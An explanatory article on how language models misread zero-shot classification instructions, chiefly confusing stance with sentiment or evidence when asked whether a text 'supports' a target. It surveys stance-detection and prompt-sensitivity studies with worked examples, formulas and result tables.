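# When language models misread zero-shot instructions: evidence from "support" read as sentiment and similar cases

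## What it means for a model to misread an instruction

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people now use them for jobs that used to need purpose-built software. Political scientists, for instance, give them thousands of social media posts and ask whether each one supports some politician or policy. The request is often a sentence or two long and includes no worked examples, which makes it a *zero-shot instruction*. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, sorts prompts by how many worked examples, or *demonstrations*, they contain. A few-shot prompt typically has 10 to 100, a one-shot prompt has one, and a zero-shot prompt has none.

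Without demonstrations, a model has only the instruction's wording to identify the task, and the same wording often fits several tasks. In the basic case of misreading, the model does one of these tasks when the researcher meant another. For example, a model asked whether a post supports a policy may instead judge whether the post sounds positive. Its answers may still be fluent and in the right format, and many will be correct because posts in favour of a policy often sound positive, so the researcher may never notice.

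### From instruction to answer

Suppose a researcher wants to know what people think of a congestion charge, a fee for driving into a city centre. The researcher writes this prompt above a post: "Does this text support the congestion charge? Answer support, oppose or neither." The three permitted answers are the *label words*. A longer prompt might add *label definitions*, sentences that say what each label word means in this task.

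The model receives all of this as one text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, describes how the library turns a conversation into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with special markers where each speaker's turn begins. A chat model continues that sequence as any other language model would. If the software omits the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may continue writing the user's message.

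A language model first represents each token as a fixed list of numbers, which its layers then revise based on the surrounding tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of "bank", which ends up with very different numbers next to "river" than next to "deposited". The numbers for "support" should likewise depend on its neighbours, which include the name of the policy, the other label words and the post itself, with any warmth or anger it contains.

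What comes out is a probability for every possible next token. In the simplest way of getting a label, the researcher compares only the permitted answers and takes the most probable:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in L} \; p(y \mid I, x)$$

Here $I$ is the instruction, $x$ the post and $L$ the set of label words. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, call this rank classification and point out a flaw: if there are many ways of saying "yes", each takes some probability away from the word "yes" itself. They therefore listed the permitted answers in the prompt. With current chat models, researchers more often let the model write a reply and take the label from it. In both methods, the task of judging the post author's position enters the procedure only through the effect of $I$ on the probabilities.

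Instructions have much effect on a model only because of further training. A model fresh from its first training on raw text may respond to a quiz question with more quiz questions, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates, because quiz pages continue that way. *Instruction tuning* trains the model on many tasks phrased as instructions, each with a good answer. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), whereas demonstrations in a prompt do not. Wei and colleagues did this in 2021 with more than 60 datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and tested the model on types of task that they had held out of the tuning. It beat the larger, untuned GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Developers now usually add training on people's preferences between answers and then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can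 check the result. The 2021 task types included sentiment analysis, which is relevant to "support". A model trained on many phrasings of "is this text positive or negative?" may have a *task prior*, a tendency to perform a familiar task whenever a prompt resembles it. This is a reason to suspect that a model could confuse support with tone, but it is not evidence that the confusion occurs.

### Three meanings of "support"

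The researcher with the congestion charge wants to know each author's *stance*, the position a text takes for or against a named target. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) asked annotators to label stance, and one of the options was "the tweeter supports the target". A text can take a stance on a target without mentioning it. For example, the paper counts "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" as a tweet against Donald Trump. *OpenStance* (2022), a study of zero-shot stance detection, uses "support" and "oppose" as its label words.

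In fact-checking research, "support" describes *evidence*. For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators compared 185,445 claims with sentences from Wikipedia. A claim counted as supported if the selected sentences alone gave strong reason to believe it, regardless of what their writer wanted or felt. *EX-FEVER* (2023) gives language models a similar task, with the labels "SUPPORT", "REFUTE" and "NOT ENOUGH INFO".

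"Support" can also mean *sentiment*, the positive or negative tone of a text regardless of its target. For example, *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (2023) includes a prompt for classifying the sentiment of a sentence as "hate", "neutral" or "support".

The three tasks take different inputs. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020), a survey, writes sentiment as a function of the text alone, $\text{Sentiment}(T)$, and stance as a function that also needs a target, $\text{Stance}(T, U \mid G)$, where $U$ is the user and $G$ the target. Evidence needs a text and a claim. Because stance depends on the target, changing the target can reverse a text's stance without changing its sentiment. For example, Mohammad and colleagues note that a tweet in favour of "legalization of abortion" is classed as against when the target is "pro-life movement".

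Researchers themselves have not distinguished the three very well. The survey criticizes studies that measure support for a target with sentiment tools, and the Fake News Challenge, a 2017 competition, treated fact-checking as a kind of stance detection. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, calls "sentiment" itself double-barrelled because the literature uses it for both emotion and opinion. The human-written text that models are trained on presumably contains all of these usages.

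The four posts below are invented. Each cell gives the label word that would be correct if "support" had the meaning at the top of the column. Evidence supports a claim, and a policy is not a claim, so the evidence column uses the claim that the charge cuts traffic.

| Post | Stance: does the author favour the charge? | Evidence: does the post give reason to believe that the charge cuts traffic? | Sentiment: does the post sound positive? |
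|---|---|---|---|
| "I love the charge. Traffic is down by a fifth and I can hear the birds again." | support | support | support |
| "Those spineless idiots on the council wasted ten years before they brought in the charge. Pathetic." | support | neither | oppose |
| "Best news all year! The court has struck down the charge and we are off to celebrate." | oppose | neither | support |
| "Traffic did fall by a fifth in the first year. I loathe the charge all the same and would scrap it tomorrow." | oppose | support | oppose |

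The *intended reading* of an instruction is the task its author meant, which here is stance. A *rival reading* is another task that the same words could plausibly describe, here evidence or sentiment. An input is an *agreement item* if the intended and rival readings give the same answer, and a *disagreement item* if they give different answers. The post about the birds is an agreement item for either rival, so a correct answer to it doesn't show which task the model performed. The post about the spineless council is a disagreement item for stance and sentiment, because it is harsh throughout but its author plainly wanted the charge sooner. The same post can be an agreement item for one pair of readings and a disagreement item for another. For the post by the author who loathes the charge, stance and sentiment give the same answer, but stance and evidence give different ones.

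A text's tone does not always match its stance. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020) counted positive and negative words in its test texts and found that 80% of the texts in favour of their target had more positive than negative words, while only 41% of the texts against their target had more negative than positive words. Counting words is a crude measure of tone, but the result suggests that a model reporting tone instead of stance would do well on supporting texts and make most of its mistakes on opposing ones.

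### Misreading and five other failures

A model *misreads* an instruction when it follows a different reading from the intended one, even though the intended one was clear enough for competent people. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) lists as a known weakness that models can misinterpret prompts in unreasonable ways, including where the situation looks unambiguous to people. A misreading produces a pattern of errors. A model that reports tone will correctly label the post about the birds and the post by the author who loathes the charge, but it will call the angry supporter an opponent and the celebrating opponent a supporter. A model that reports evidence will get only the post about the birds right, and will answer "neither" to the two posts that contain no facts about traffic. So it matters which wrong answer the model gives, as well as how often it is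 wrong.

Many errors have other causes, most obviously that the model lacks the skill. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) separates inferring the task from carrying it out, and a model can infer the task correctly but still fail to carry it out. Older models that miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" gave a number, as the question required, but the wrong one. Errors from missing skill concentrate on hard inputs and persist when the researcher restates the task more clearly or adds demonstrations.

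A model that cannot work out stance may fall back on tone as the best available clue, and its errors would look just like those of a model that misread the instruction. A second prompt that rules out the sentiment reading, for example by adding "ignore the tone", can distinguish the two cases. If the model now labels the angry supporter and the celebrating opponent correctly, it had the skill all along. If it still gets them wrong, the question remains open, because it may have misread the second prompt too. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, makes the general point that a single failed task is rarely enough to rule out an ability.

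A broken output format is easier to spot. For example, a model told to answer with one of three words may write "The author seems broadly in favour". A person can find the right answer in that reply, but the scoring program can't. The problem is harder to see when the program compares probabilities. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) shows that different names for one thing, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability, so a correct option can lose because the model puts much of its probability on a synonym outside the list. Format errors shrink or disappear when a person reads the replies or the researcher changes the scoring.

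Some models also react erratically to wording. "Does this text support the charge?" and "Is this text in support of the charge?" should get the same answer, but an erratic model's answers flip between such paraphrases in no particular direction, on both agreement and disagreement items. Answers should change when the meaning of the instruction changes. For example, *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) includes instructions that ask for the language in which a text is *not* written. A misreading may also depend on wording, but when it appears under some wordings and not others, the answers change on the disagreement items, and the wrong answers are those the rival reading would give.

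Another failure comes from the input. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, gave six models, all from 2024 or earlier, an instruction such as "translate this" together with a text that contained a question or a task. A model asked to translate a maths problem would sometimes solve it instead. The larger of their two Llama 3.1 models scored 0.92 on translating maths problems but 0.09 on translating long passages that ended in a question. Length was one sign of the failure, because a translation should be about as long as the original and an answer to the question is far shorter. The equivalent in the congestion charge study would be a model that replies to a post ending "So who's with me?" If the researcher deletes the question from the post, this failure goes away, whereas a misreading of "support" would remain.

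Finally, the instruction may be too vague for anyone. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash", which doesn't specify what the table should include. A sign of this vagueness is that competent readers give different answers to the same instruction, and a model that picks one of the reasonable readings has made no mistake. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) checks for this by giving the same instructions to human annotators and models.

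The congestion charge prompt is slightly ambiguous. It asks whether "this text" supports the charge, and a careful reader of the post that reports less traffic and then calls for repeal could say that the text supports the charge but its author does not. Asking about "the author of this text" removes the ambiguity. *Beyond Facts (2025)* describes a similar borderline case. Models had to judge how well a response answered a query with the help of an article, but the query was missing, and they often judged how well the response summarised the article instead. Switching to a related task resembles a misreading, but the prompt was defective, and the models should have pointed out that the query was missing.

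People also disagree for reasons unrelated to the instruction. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, found that human coders disagreed on 19.5% of documents that mentioned Trump and 34.0% of those that did not, largely because they lacked context. Mohammad and colleagues used a detailed questionnaire and got 73.1% agreement on stance, then set aside every tweet on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed. "Clear enough for competent people" is therefore a matter of degree, and the strength of a claim that a model misread an instruction depends on how well people agree on the items used to support it.

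### Following an instruction and having the task right

*Instruction following* means that the output changes as the instruction requires. Developers often train and test it through constraints that a program can check. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes one such training recipe. For the congestion charge, a program could check that the reply is one of three words. A model that reports tone would pass this check. It would also pass if the researcher asked for capital letters or told it to swap "support" and "oppose". After the swap, every label would flip as requested but still reflect tone.

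*Task comprehension* is the stronger property of correctly identifying the intended task. Evidence for it comes from correct answers on disagreement items and on changed versions of the task, such as the same post with a new target. A model with task comprehension would label the celebrating post "oppose" when the target is the charge and "support" when the target is the court's decision. A model that reports tone would answer "support" both times.

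People also dispute whether a model that passed every such test would *understand* the task as a person does. Barolo holds that models have not understood a single word of their training text in that way. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) makes a related argument, that one output can count as a success or a failure depending on how one describes the task. If Poland moved its capital tomorrow, "Warsaw" would be a wrong answer to the question about the capital, but for a while it would still be a good prediction of what people write. Experiments on outputs can establish which description of the task fits a model's answers, and over what range of inputs. "Understand" has only that behavioural sense here.

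## Stance and sentiment: how models handle "support"

Political scientists were confusing tone with position before chat models existed. In *Sentiment is Not Stance* (2023), Bestvater and Monroe argued that tools built to measure sentiment often do badly on stance, and recommended training separate models for it. They worked with 3,660 tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, each hand-labeled "positive" or "negative" for sentiment and "support" or "oppose" for stance. Researchers can use these paired labels to check whether a language model gives one when asked for the other.

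### Tweets about Brett Kavanaugh

Liu and Shi (2024), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Text Classification in Political Science*, gave these tweets to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral Medium. Their zero-shot instruction asked for the stance "the author expresses toward the confirmation of Brett Kavanaugh" and allowed only the answers "approve" and "oppose". "Approve" means nearly the same as "support", and the instruction is clearer than the congestion charge prompt because it asks about the author. Both models still scored below 60%.

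The score is F1, which most studies of stance use. For a label $k$ it is

$$F_{1,k} = \frac{2\,TP_k}{2\,TP_k + FP_k + FN_k}$$

where $TP_k$ is the number of texts that the model correctly labels $k$, $FP_k$ the number that it wrongly labels $k$, and $FN_k$ the number that belong under $k$ but get another label. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels. With two equally common labels, guessing scores about 50%, so these models were not far above chance. On the sentiment of the same tweets they scored 84% and 88%.

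Both models wrongly answered "oppose" for a tweet that accuses Democrats of jumping on "the bandwagon of sketchy allegations" against Kavanaugh after turning their backs on Bill Clinton's victims. The tweet is hostile throughout, but towards Kavanaugh's opponents. Liu and Shi attribute the error to the models mistaking negative sentiment towards a third party for opposition to Kavanaugh. This is the same mistake as calling the angry supporter of the congestion charge an opponent.

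To repair the prompt, Liu and Shi picked 80 varied tweets with human labels and had a language model explain each label and condense the explanations into rules. The new prompt tells the model to consider emotional tone only if it directly influences the stance, and lists what counts as approval, including mocking Kavanaugh's accusers and frustration at delays to his confirmation. Using this prompt, still without worked examples, Mistral Medium scored 91.69% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 92.59%. The correlation between the stance and sentiment labels fell from 0.38 to 0.14.

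This is close to a documented misreading, but the evidence has two weaknesses. If the models had reported only tone, their stance labels would have matched their sentiment labels and the correlation would have been 1. At 0.38, tone can account for only some of the answers, and even perfect labels would show some correlation because people often write warmly about what they support. The new prompt also both ruled out tone and explained the politics of the confirmation fight, so it would have helped a model that had understood the question but couldn't work out what an attack on the accusers implied. A prompt with the sentence about tone but without the political explanation would have separated these explanations better.

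The confusion also appeared in the other direction. When Liu and Shi had a language model derive rules for *sentiment* from the 80 tweets, its description of positive texts included "support" and its description of negative ones included "opposition". They replaced "opposition" with "condemnation" and "approval" with "affirmation" by hand. The model may have summarised its examples accurately, if most of the positive tweets were supportive, but anyone using the unedited rules would have measured a mixture of sentiment and stance.

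### What a sentiment prompt measures

Burnham tested how GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B respond when a researcher asks for "sentiment". He used two sets of tweets labeled by people. The first had 2,390 tweets about politicians, labeled for support, opposition or no opinion. The second, from a competition for language software called SemEval-2017, had 2,000 tweets labeled for positive, negative or neutral tone.

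Each model classified the texts under separate prompts. One described stance and asked for it, another did the same for *valence* (how positive or negative the emotion in a text is), and a third asked for sentiment without defining it. Burnham compared the answers with the human labels using Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation.

The stance prompt performed best on the tweets about politicians with all three models, followed by the sentiment prompt and then the valence prompt. The stance prompt's lead was large with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Llama 3 8B was generally poor at recovering stance, which Burnham takes as a reason to validate a model on the task before using it.

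Burnham then compared the models' answers with each other. Texts that a model labeled positive, negative or neutral under the sentiment prompt most often got the same label under the valence prompt. Sentiment and stance labels agreed much less. He concludes that models mostly take "sentiment" to mean emotional tone, and that researchers who use a sentiment prompt to measure opinion should expect at most about two thirds of the labels to be right. On the SemEval tweets, the valence prompt did slightly better than the sentiment prompt with every model, which fits his suspicion that models also take "sentiment" to mean "opinion" to a small degree.

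The two-thirds figure helps in thinking about the congestion charge study because it gives a rough idea of how well tone substitutes for stance. A model that reported tone instead of stance without saying so could be right about two thirds of the time on tweets like these, and a researcher who read a dozen of its answers might well be satisfied.

None of this shows a model misreading "support". The models that returned tone were asked for sentiment, and tone is a reasonable answer to that. The mistake would lie with a researcher who wanted opinions but asked for sentiment. When Burnham asked the two larger models for stance, they did much better, so they can distinguish the two tasks to a considerable degree. The confusion that Liu and Shi describe is therefore not inevitable. It is hard to say why Burnham's results differed from theirs, because his models were mostly stronger, his stance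 prompt described the task, and his tweets were about other people.

### Changing the tone and keeping the stance

An older experiment manipulated tone directly. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, Allaway and McKeown trained two classifiers on 13,477 labelled pairs of a comment and a topic from their dataset, VAST, which is built from comments on New York Times debates. Both classifiers used BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT-joint read the comment and topic together, and TGA Net also drew on similar topics from its training data. Because the classifiers learned the task from examples and had no instruction to misread, the experiment could show only whether they had learned to rely on tone.

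Allaway and McKeown changed the tone of test comments from mostly positive to mostly negative, or the reverse, by replacing positive or negative words with listed synonyms of the opposite polarity. The swaps were meant to leave the stance unchanged. A classifier that relies on tone should do worse when the new tone conflicts with the stance and better when the two agree. The table gives F1 in percent before and after the swaps.

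| Comment and change | Expected if the classifier leans on tone | BERT-joint | TGA Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour, made negative | worse | 71 → 69 | 74 → 67 |
| In favour, made positive | better | 71 → 74 | 71 → 70 |
| Against, made negative | better | 76 → 80 | 70 → 74 |
| Against, made positive | worse | 75 → 71 | 75 → 74 |

Seven of the eight changes go in the expected direction, but the largest is seven points. Both classifiers therefore relied partly on tone. The pattern is similar for the unaltered comments, where BERT-joint scored 73% on comments in favour with mostly positive words and 65% on those with mostly negative words.

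The swap probably didn't always preserve the stance. One comment against guns on campus complains that nobody had cited a student with a gun who saved someone from "something terrible". The swap changed "terrible" to "tremendous", and it isn't obvious how a human reader would interpret the result. Allaway and McKeown acknowledge noise in the altered examples. Damaged sentences could explain some of the drop in scores, but they wouldn't explain why scores rose where the new tone agreed with the stance.

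### A lean towards one answer

Errors that look like a sentiment reading can also come from a model's preference for certain label words. In *Benchmarking zero-shot stance detection with FlanT5-XXL*, Aiyappa, Senthilmani and colleagues (2024) tested an instruction-tuned Google model with 11 billion parameters. They put the same question in several forms. One asked for the statement's attitude to the target, with "positive", "negative" and "neutral" as answers. Another asked for its stance, with "favor", "against" and "neutral". Others asked whether it was true that the statement was in favour of the target, against it, *not* in favour, or *not* against. For each form, they tried nine paraphrases of the sentence that listed the permitted answers.

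A consistent model should do equally well whether the prompt proposes that a tweet is in favour or that it is against, since one answer determines the other. FlanT5-XXL's scores differed between the two, and adding "not" changed them too. These differences were statistically significant when the researchers took the model's most probable answer. They also found a bias towards positive labels, which they think may partly explain why scores depended on how they picked the answer.

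One way to correct for such a lean is to run the prompt without the tweet, see how probable each answer is anyway, and divide that out:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in L} \; \frac{p(y \mid I, x)}{p(y \mid I)}$$

As before, $I$ is the instruction, $x$ the tweet and $L$ the set of label words. If "positive" is likely without a tweet, it now needs more evidence from the tweet to be chosen. With this correction, most differences between prompts were no longer significant.

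A model would mislabel the celebrating opponent of the congestion charge as a supporter if it read "support" as sentiment, but also if it was biased towards positive labels. Errors on cheerful opponents alone are therefore poor evidence of a misreading. The angry supporter is a better test, because a model that labels by tone would call this person an opponent, while a model with a positive bias would, if anything, be more likely to label them correctly. Despite its quirks, FlanT5-XXL matched or beat models trained specifically for stance on some of the benchmarks, which is further evidence that a bare instruction can be enough.

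In *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning*, Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2021) report a smaller observation involving the word "support". They trained a model on yes-or-no questions about texts from 43 sources, then tested it on kinds of task it had not seen. For tweets about atheism, they wrote two questions with similar meanings, "Does this post support atheism?" and "Is the post against having religious beliefs?" The model was much less accurate on the first. Zhong and colleagues suspect that it could not connect the abstract word "atheism" to anything in the tweets.

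Reading "support" as sentiment would produce the same gap. For example, if a tweet joyfully praises God, a model that reports its tone would wrongly answer yes when asked whether the tweet supports atheism, but correctly answer no when asked whether it is against religious beliefs. The two questions differ both in how they name the target and in whether they ask about support or opposition, so comparing them can't show which explanation is correct. Experiments that change only the label words are better suited to that.

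### Models from 2025 and 2026

The models in these studies are old now, and newer ones do considerably better. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, October 2026) compared Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of options, with four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers used all 3,006 test items from VAST and 2,584 from ZS-CSD, a set of Chinese conversations in which the model must judge the last speaker's stance. The prompts contained short label definitions but no worked examples, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the general-purpose models.

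GPT-5.6 reached a macro-F1 of 78.1% on VAST and 73.6% on the conversations. The table shows the F1 for each label on VAST, in percent, and the number of errors of each kind on the conversations. In a "favour–against" error, the model labelled a supporter as an opponent or the other way round.

| Model | VAST: favour | VAST: against | VAST: neutral | Conversations: favour–against errors | Conversations: errors involving neutral |
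|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 72.7 | 77.1 | 83.9 | 373 | 702 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66.8 | 74.2 | 81.0 | 275 | 803 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 65.5 | 73.9 | 82.0 | 462 | 711 |
| GPT-5.6 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 82.1 | 35 | 620 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.3 | 75.4 | 77.9 | 101 | 609 |

All five models do best on the neutral label, which shows that their answers depend at least on whether the text is related to the target. Allaway and McKeown made most of VAST's neutral items by pairing a comment with an unrelated topic. Such a comment may be furious or delighted, but it takes no position on that topic, so a model that reported tone and ignored the target would get many of these items wrong.

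Once the models have established that a text is relevant, they could still be labelling it by tone. The counts of positive and negative words in VAST allow a rough check. Suppose a model faced 100 comments in favour and 100 against, and judged each one only by whether positive or negative words were more common. At the rates given earlier, it would get 80 supporters and 41 opponents right. If it gave all the others the opposite label, its F1 would be 67% for "favour" and 51% for "against". The actual models scored four to eight points higher on "against" than on "favour", the reverse of the pattern expected from the word counts. This is only weak evidence that they were doing something other than labelling by tone, because a language model may well detect anger in a comment with no angry words.

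A sentiment reading should be most visible in the conversation reversals. GPT-5.6 made 35 of them, about 1.4% of the test items, while Qwen3.8-Flash made 462, or 18%. Tone is only one possible cause of Qwen3.8-Flash's reversals. Li and colleagues suspect that Jev, which made 373, had trouble working out who was replying to what. Agreeing with a critic means opposing the target, so a model that misidentifies what a reply refers to can reverse a stance regardless of tone. The comparison between models is also not quite even, because GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 received up to 100 and 25 items at a time, respectively, while the others received one.

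The low number of reversals doesn't rule out that GPT-5.6 sometimes reports tone instead of stance. A model that reports tone would label a calm supporter neutral and an excited speaker with no position a supporter. Both mistakes count as errors involving neutral, and GPT-5.6 made 620 of those. Many of them may be disagreements about what counts as neutral. Even on VAST, human annotators agreed with one another only 75% of the time.

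The effect of worked examples also points to neutrality. In *A Systematic Comparison of Prompting and Multi-Agent Methods for LLM-based Stance Detection*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on 14 stance tasks. A plain zero-shot prompt averaged 61.7%, while a prompt with one worked example, including the reasoning behind its label, averaged 73.6%. Two methods in which several copies of a model debate the answer cost far more to run and averaged 68.9% and 62.9%.

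An improvement of 12 points from one example is what we would expect if the models had been misreading the instruction, but how well it supports that explanation depends on which tasks improved. The averages below, calculated from Dai and colleagues' scores for each target, compare tweets about three US politicians, where the only labels are "favor" and "against", with tweets about four pandemic topics, where "none" is also an option.

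| Model | Politicians, zero-shot | Politicians, one example | Pandemic, zero-shot | Pandemic, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 71.4 | 79.3 | 39.3 | 72.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.7 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.2 | 88.6 | 72.0 | 85.1 |

Most of the gain from the example came where the model had to decide whether a tweet took any position at all. If the main problem were that models mistook anger for opposition, the example should also have helped a good deal with the politicians, because people are rude whether they support or oppose a politician. The topics differ in other ways, so this is suggestive at best, but the simplest explanation is that one example showed the models how readily to use "none".

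Atheism was the hardest of the six SemEval-2016 targets for 11 of the 15 models with the plain prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.8% on it with that prompt and 80.0% with one worked example. The model evidently had the skill, so the plain prompt probably left something about the task unclear. The unclear part may have been the tone of religious tweets, or whether praising God counts as a position on atheism when the tweet never mentions atheism. Dai and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, and suggest that examples with reasoning help with implicit stances.

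The breakdowns in these comparisons are by label, target, target type and length of conversation. None of them separates disagreement items from agreement items, and an overall score can't stand in for that. If a share $a$ of the texts are agreement items, then

$$\text{accuracy} = a \cdot \text{accuracy}_{\text{agree}} + (1 - a) \cdot \text{accuracy}_{\text{disagree}}$$

With $a = 0.8$, a model that always reports tone correctly is right 80% of the time. A model that reports stance, as asked, but makes mistakes on a fifth of the texts of each kind has the same accuracy. The tweets Liu and Shi used were labelled for both stance and tone, which is what is needed to tell such models apart. Accuracy on just the angry supporters and cheerful opponents would have been more informative than a correlation over all the tweets.

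Even that figure would need careful interpretation, because models can use shortcuts other than tone. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that assumed support for environmental protection, apparently because most people regard it as just. In another example, a tweet was sarcastic about Donald Trump without backing Kamala Harris. The model reviewed its own answer, flagged the label as unreasonable, and still settled on support for Trump. Tone could explain the second error, since sarcasm often sounds like praise, but it doesn't explain the first well. A model that guesses the majority view could correctly label an angry supporter of a popular policy without working out the author's position. To detect this, the test would also need supporters of very unpopular policies.

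## Experiments that change the instruction and keep the input

Most studies of "support" compare a model's labels with human labels to see which task the errors fit. Changing the instruction and keeping the text the same tests more directly whether a model uses the instruction at all. Suppose a researcher shows a model the angry post about the spineless council and asks first whether its author favours the congestion charge, then whether the post is in French. A model that uses both questions should answer yes and then no. If it answers yes both times, changing the question made no difference.

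This only works when the two questions have different correct answers. If the researcher had asked whether the post is about local government, "yes" would have been the correct answer to both questions. These experiments therefore also need disagreement items, but the correct answers differ between two tasks that the researcher spells out rather than between two readings of one instruction.

### Misleading and irrelevant prompts

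The best-known experiment of this kind, in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021), used natural language inference, a task in which the model reads two pieces of text and judges whether the second follows from the first. For example, "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" does not follow from a report that nobody has found any yet.

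Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 prompts for this task and used the same text pairs with all of them. *Instructive* prompts describe the task properly. *Misleading* prompts ask for a different task, either related (is this a paraphrase?) or unrelated (is this French?). *Irrelevant* prompts put an unrelated sentence, such as a remark about zoning, between the two texts. The model always had to answer yes or no, and the researchers scored it on inference whatever the prompt asked for.

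Without examples, most of the models tested did little better than guessing, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The exception was T0, a family of instruction-tuned models whose training had included no inference tasks. The table gives its zero-shot accuracy on inference, in percent, for some of the prompts. T0++ is a version trained on more datasets.

| Kind of prompt | Wording | T0, 3 billion parameters | T0, 11 billion | T0++, 11 billion |
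|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | "Does this imply that…" | 66.8 | 80.1 | 86.6 |
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that…" | 64.3 | 71.1 | 77.3 |
| Misleading, related task | "Can that be paraphrased as…" | 63.9 | 72.6 | 76.2 |
| Misleading, unrelated task | "Is this grammatically correct?" | 68.6 | 63.9 | 77.6 |
| Misleading, unrelated task | "Is the sentiment positive?" | 64.6 | 63.2 | 73.7 |
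| Misleading, unrelated task | "Is this French?" | 56.7 | 52.7 | 48.4 |
| Irrelevant | a remark about Middle English inflections | 67.5 | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Irrelevant | "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities." | 57.0 | 63.2 | 50.2 |

The sentiment prompt produced the reverse of the mistake in the stance studies. The researchers asked about tone, but 74% of T0++'s answers were correct for the inference task. A passage's tone should have almost nothing to do with whether another sentence follows from it, so a model that classified tone would presumably have scored around 50%.

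The grammar prompt allows a more exact check because all the texts are grammatical. A model that answered the question would say yes every time, which Webson and Pavlick calculate would give an accuracy of 52.7%. T0++ scored 77.6%, about the same as with one of the proper instructions.

But T0++ didn't ignore every misleading prompt. When asked whether the text was French, it scored 48.4%. If always answering yes gives 52.7%, always answering no gives 47.3%, so this is roughly the score we would expect if T0++ had answered the question.

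The effect of the wording depended on the model. The smallest T0 averaged 65.7% on the ten instructive prompts and 64.8% on the five that asked for an unrelated task, so the wording hardly mattered. T0++ averaged 82.4% and 63.5% on the same two sets, and it was the only model whose scores differed significantly between all the kinds of prompt. More instruction tuning seems to have made the model more sensitive to the instruction, although it still scored far too high on some of the wrong prompts.

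Webson and Pavlick's most quoted finding is that models learn just as fast with irrelevant prompts as with instructive ones. This comes from a different set-up, in which most of the models first trained on 4 to 256 examples. After 32 examples, the smallest T0 had a median accuracy of 76.0% with irrelevant prompts and 75.5% with instructive ones. Models can learn the task from the examples themselves, so the zero-shot results are better evidence about how models use instructions.

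### The same prompts given to people

Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with misleading or irrelevant prompts. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, they and two colleagues tested this assumption by giving lightly edited versions of 22 of the prompts to crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker answered one test question and then four control questions. The researchers excluded 93 people who finished suspiciously fast, leaving 504.

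They also fixed a weakness of the original experiment by hand-picking text pairs for every misleading prompt so that the requested task and inference always had opposite answers. In one pair, the first text states that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the second states that a female rabbit is a buck. A worker should answer yes when asked whether the two texts share a lot of words, but no when asked whether the second follows from the first.

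The original argument rested on three assumptions about how well people would do at inference:

| Assumption | Did it hold for people? |
|---|---|
| Better with instructive prompts than with misleading ones | Yes |
| Better with instructive prompts than with irrelevant ones | No |
| Better with instructive prompts than with no instruction | Yes |

People who saw an irrelevant remark mostly ignored it and judged whether the second text followed from the first. With the remark about Middle English, people scored 79% on inference, T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, scored 83%, GPT-4 scored 75%, and GPT-3.5 scored 67%. Doing well with an irrelevant prompt therefore isn't evidence that a model treats prompts differently from how people do.

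These irrelevant prompts may work because their layout hints at an instruction. They end with the second text in quotation marks, followed by a question mark, which naturally reads as asking whether the quoted sentence is true. When Webson and Pavlick removed this punctuation in their earlier experiments with training examples, two of the three models they tried got substantially worse with the irrelevant prompts.

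Only the part of the original conclusion about misleading prompts still holds. People generally did what these prompts asked, so they scored badly on inference. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to judge inference anyway. Training on inference tasks can't be the whole explanation, because Flan-T5 had that training but T0++ did not. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 behaved more like people, though its results varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

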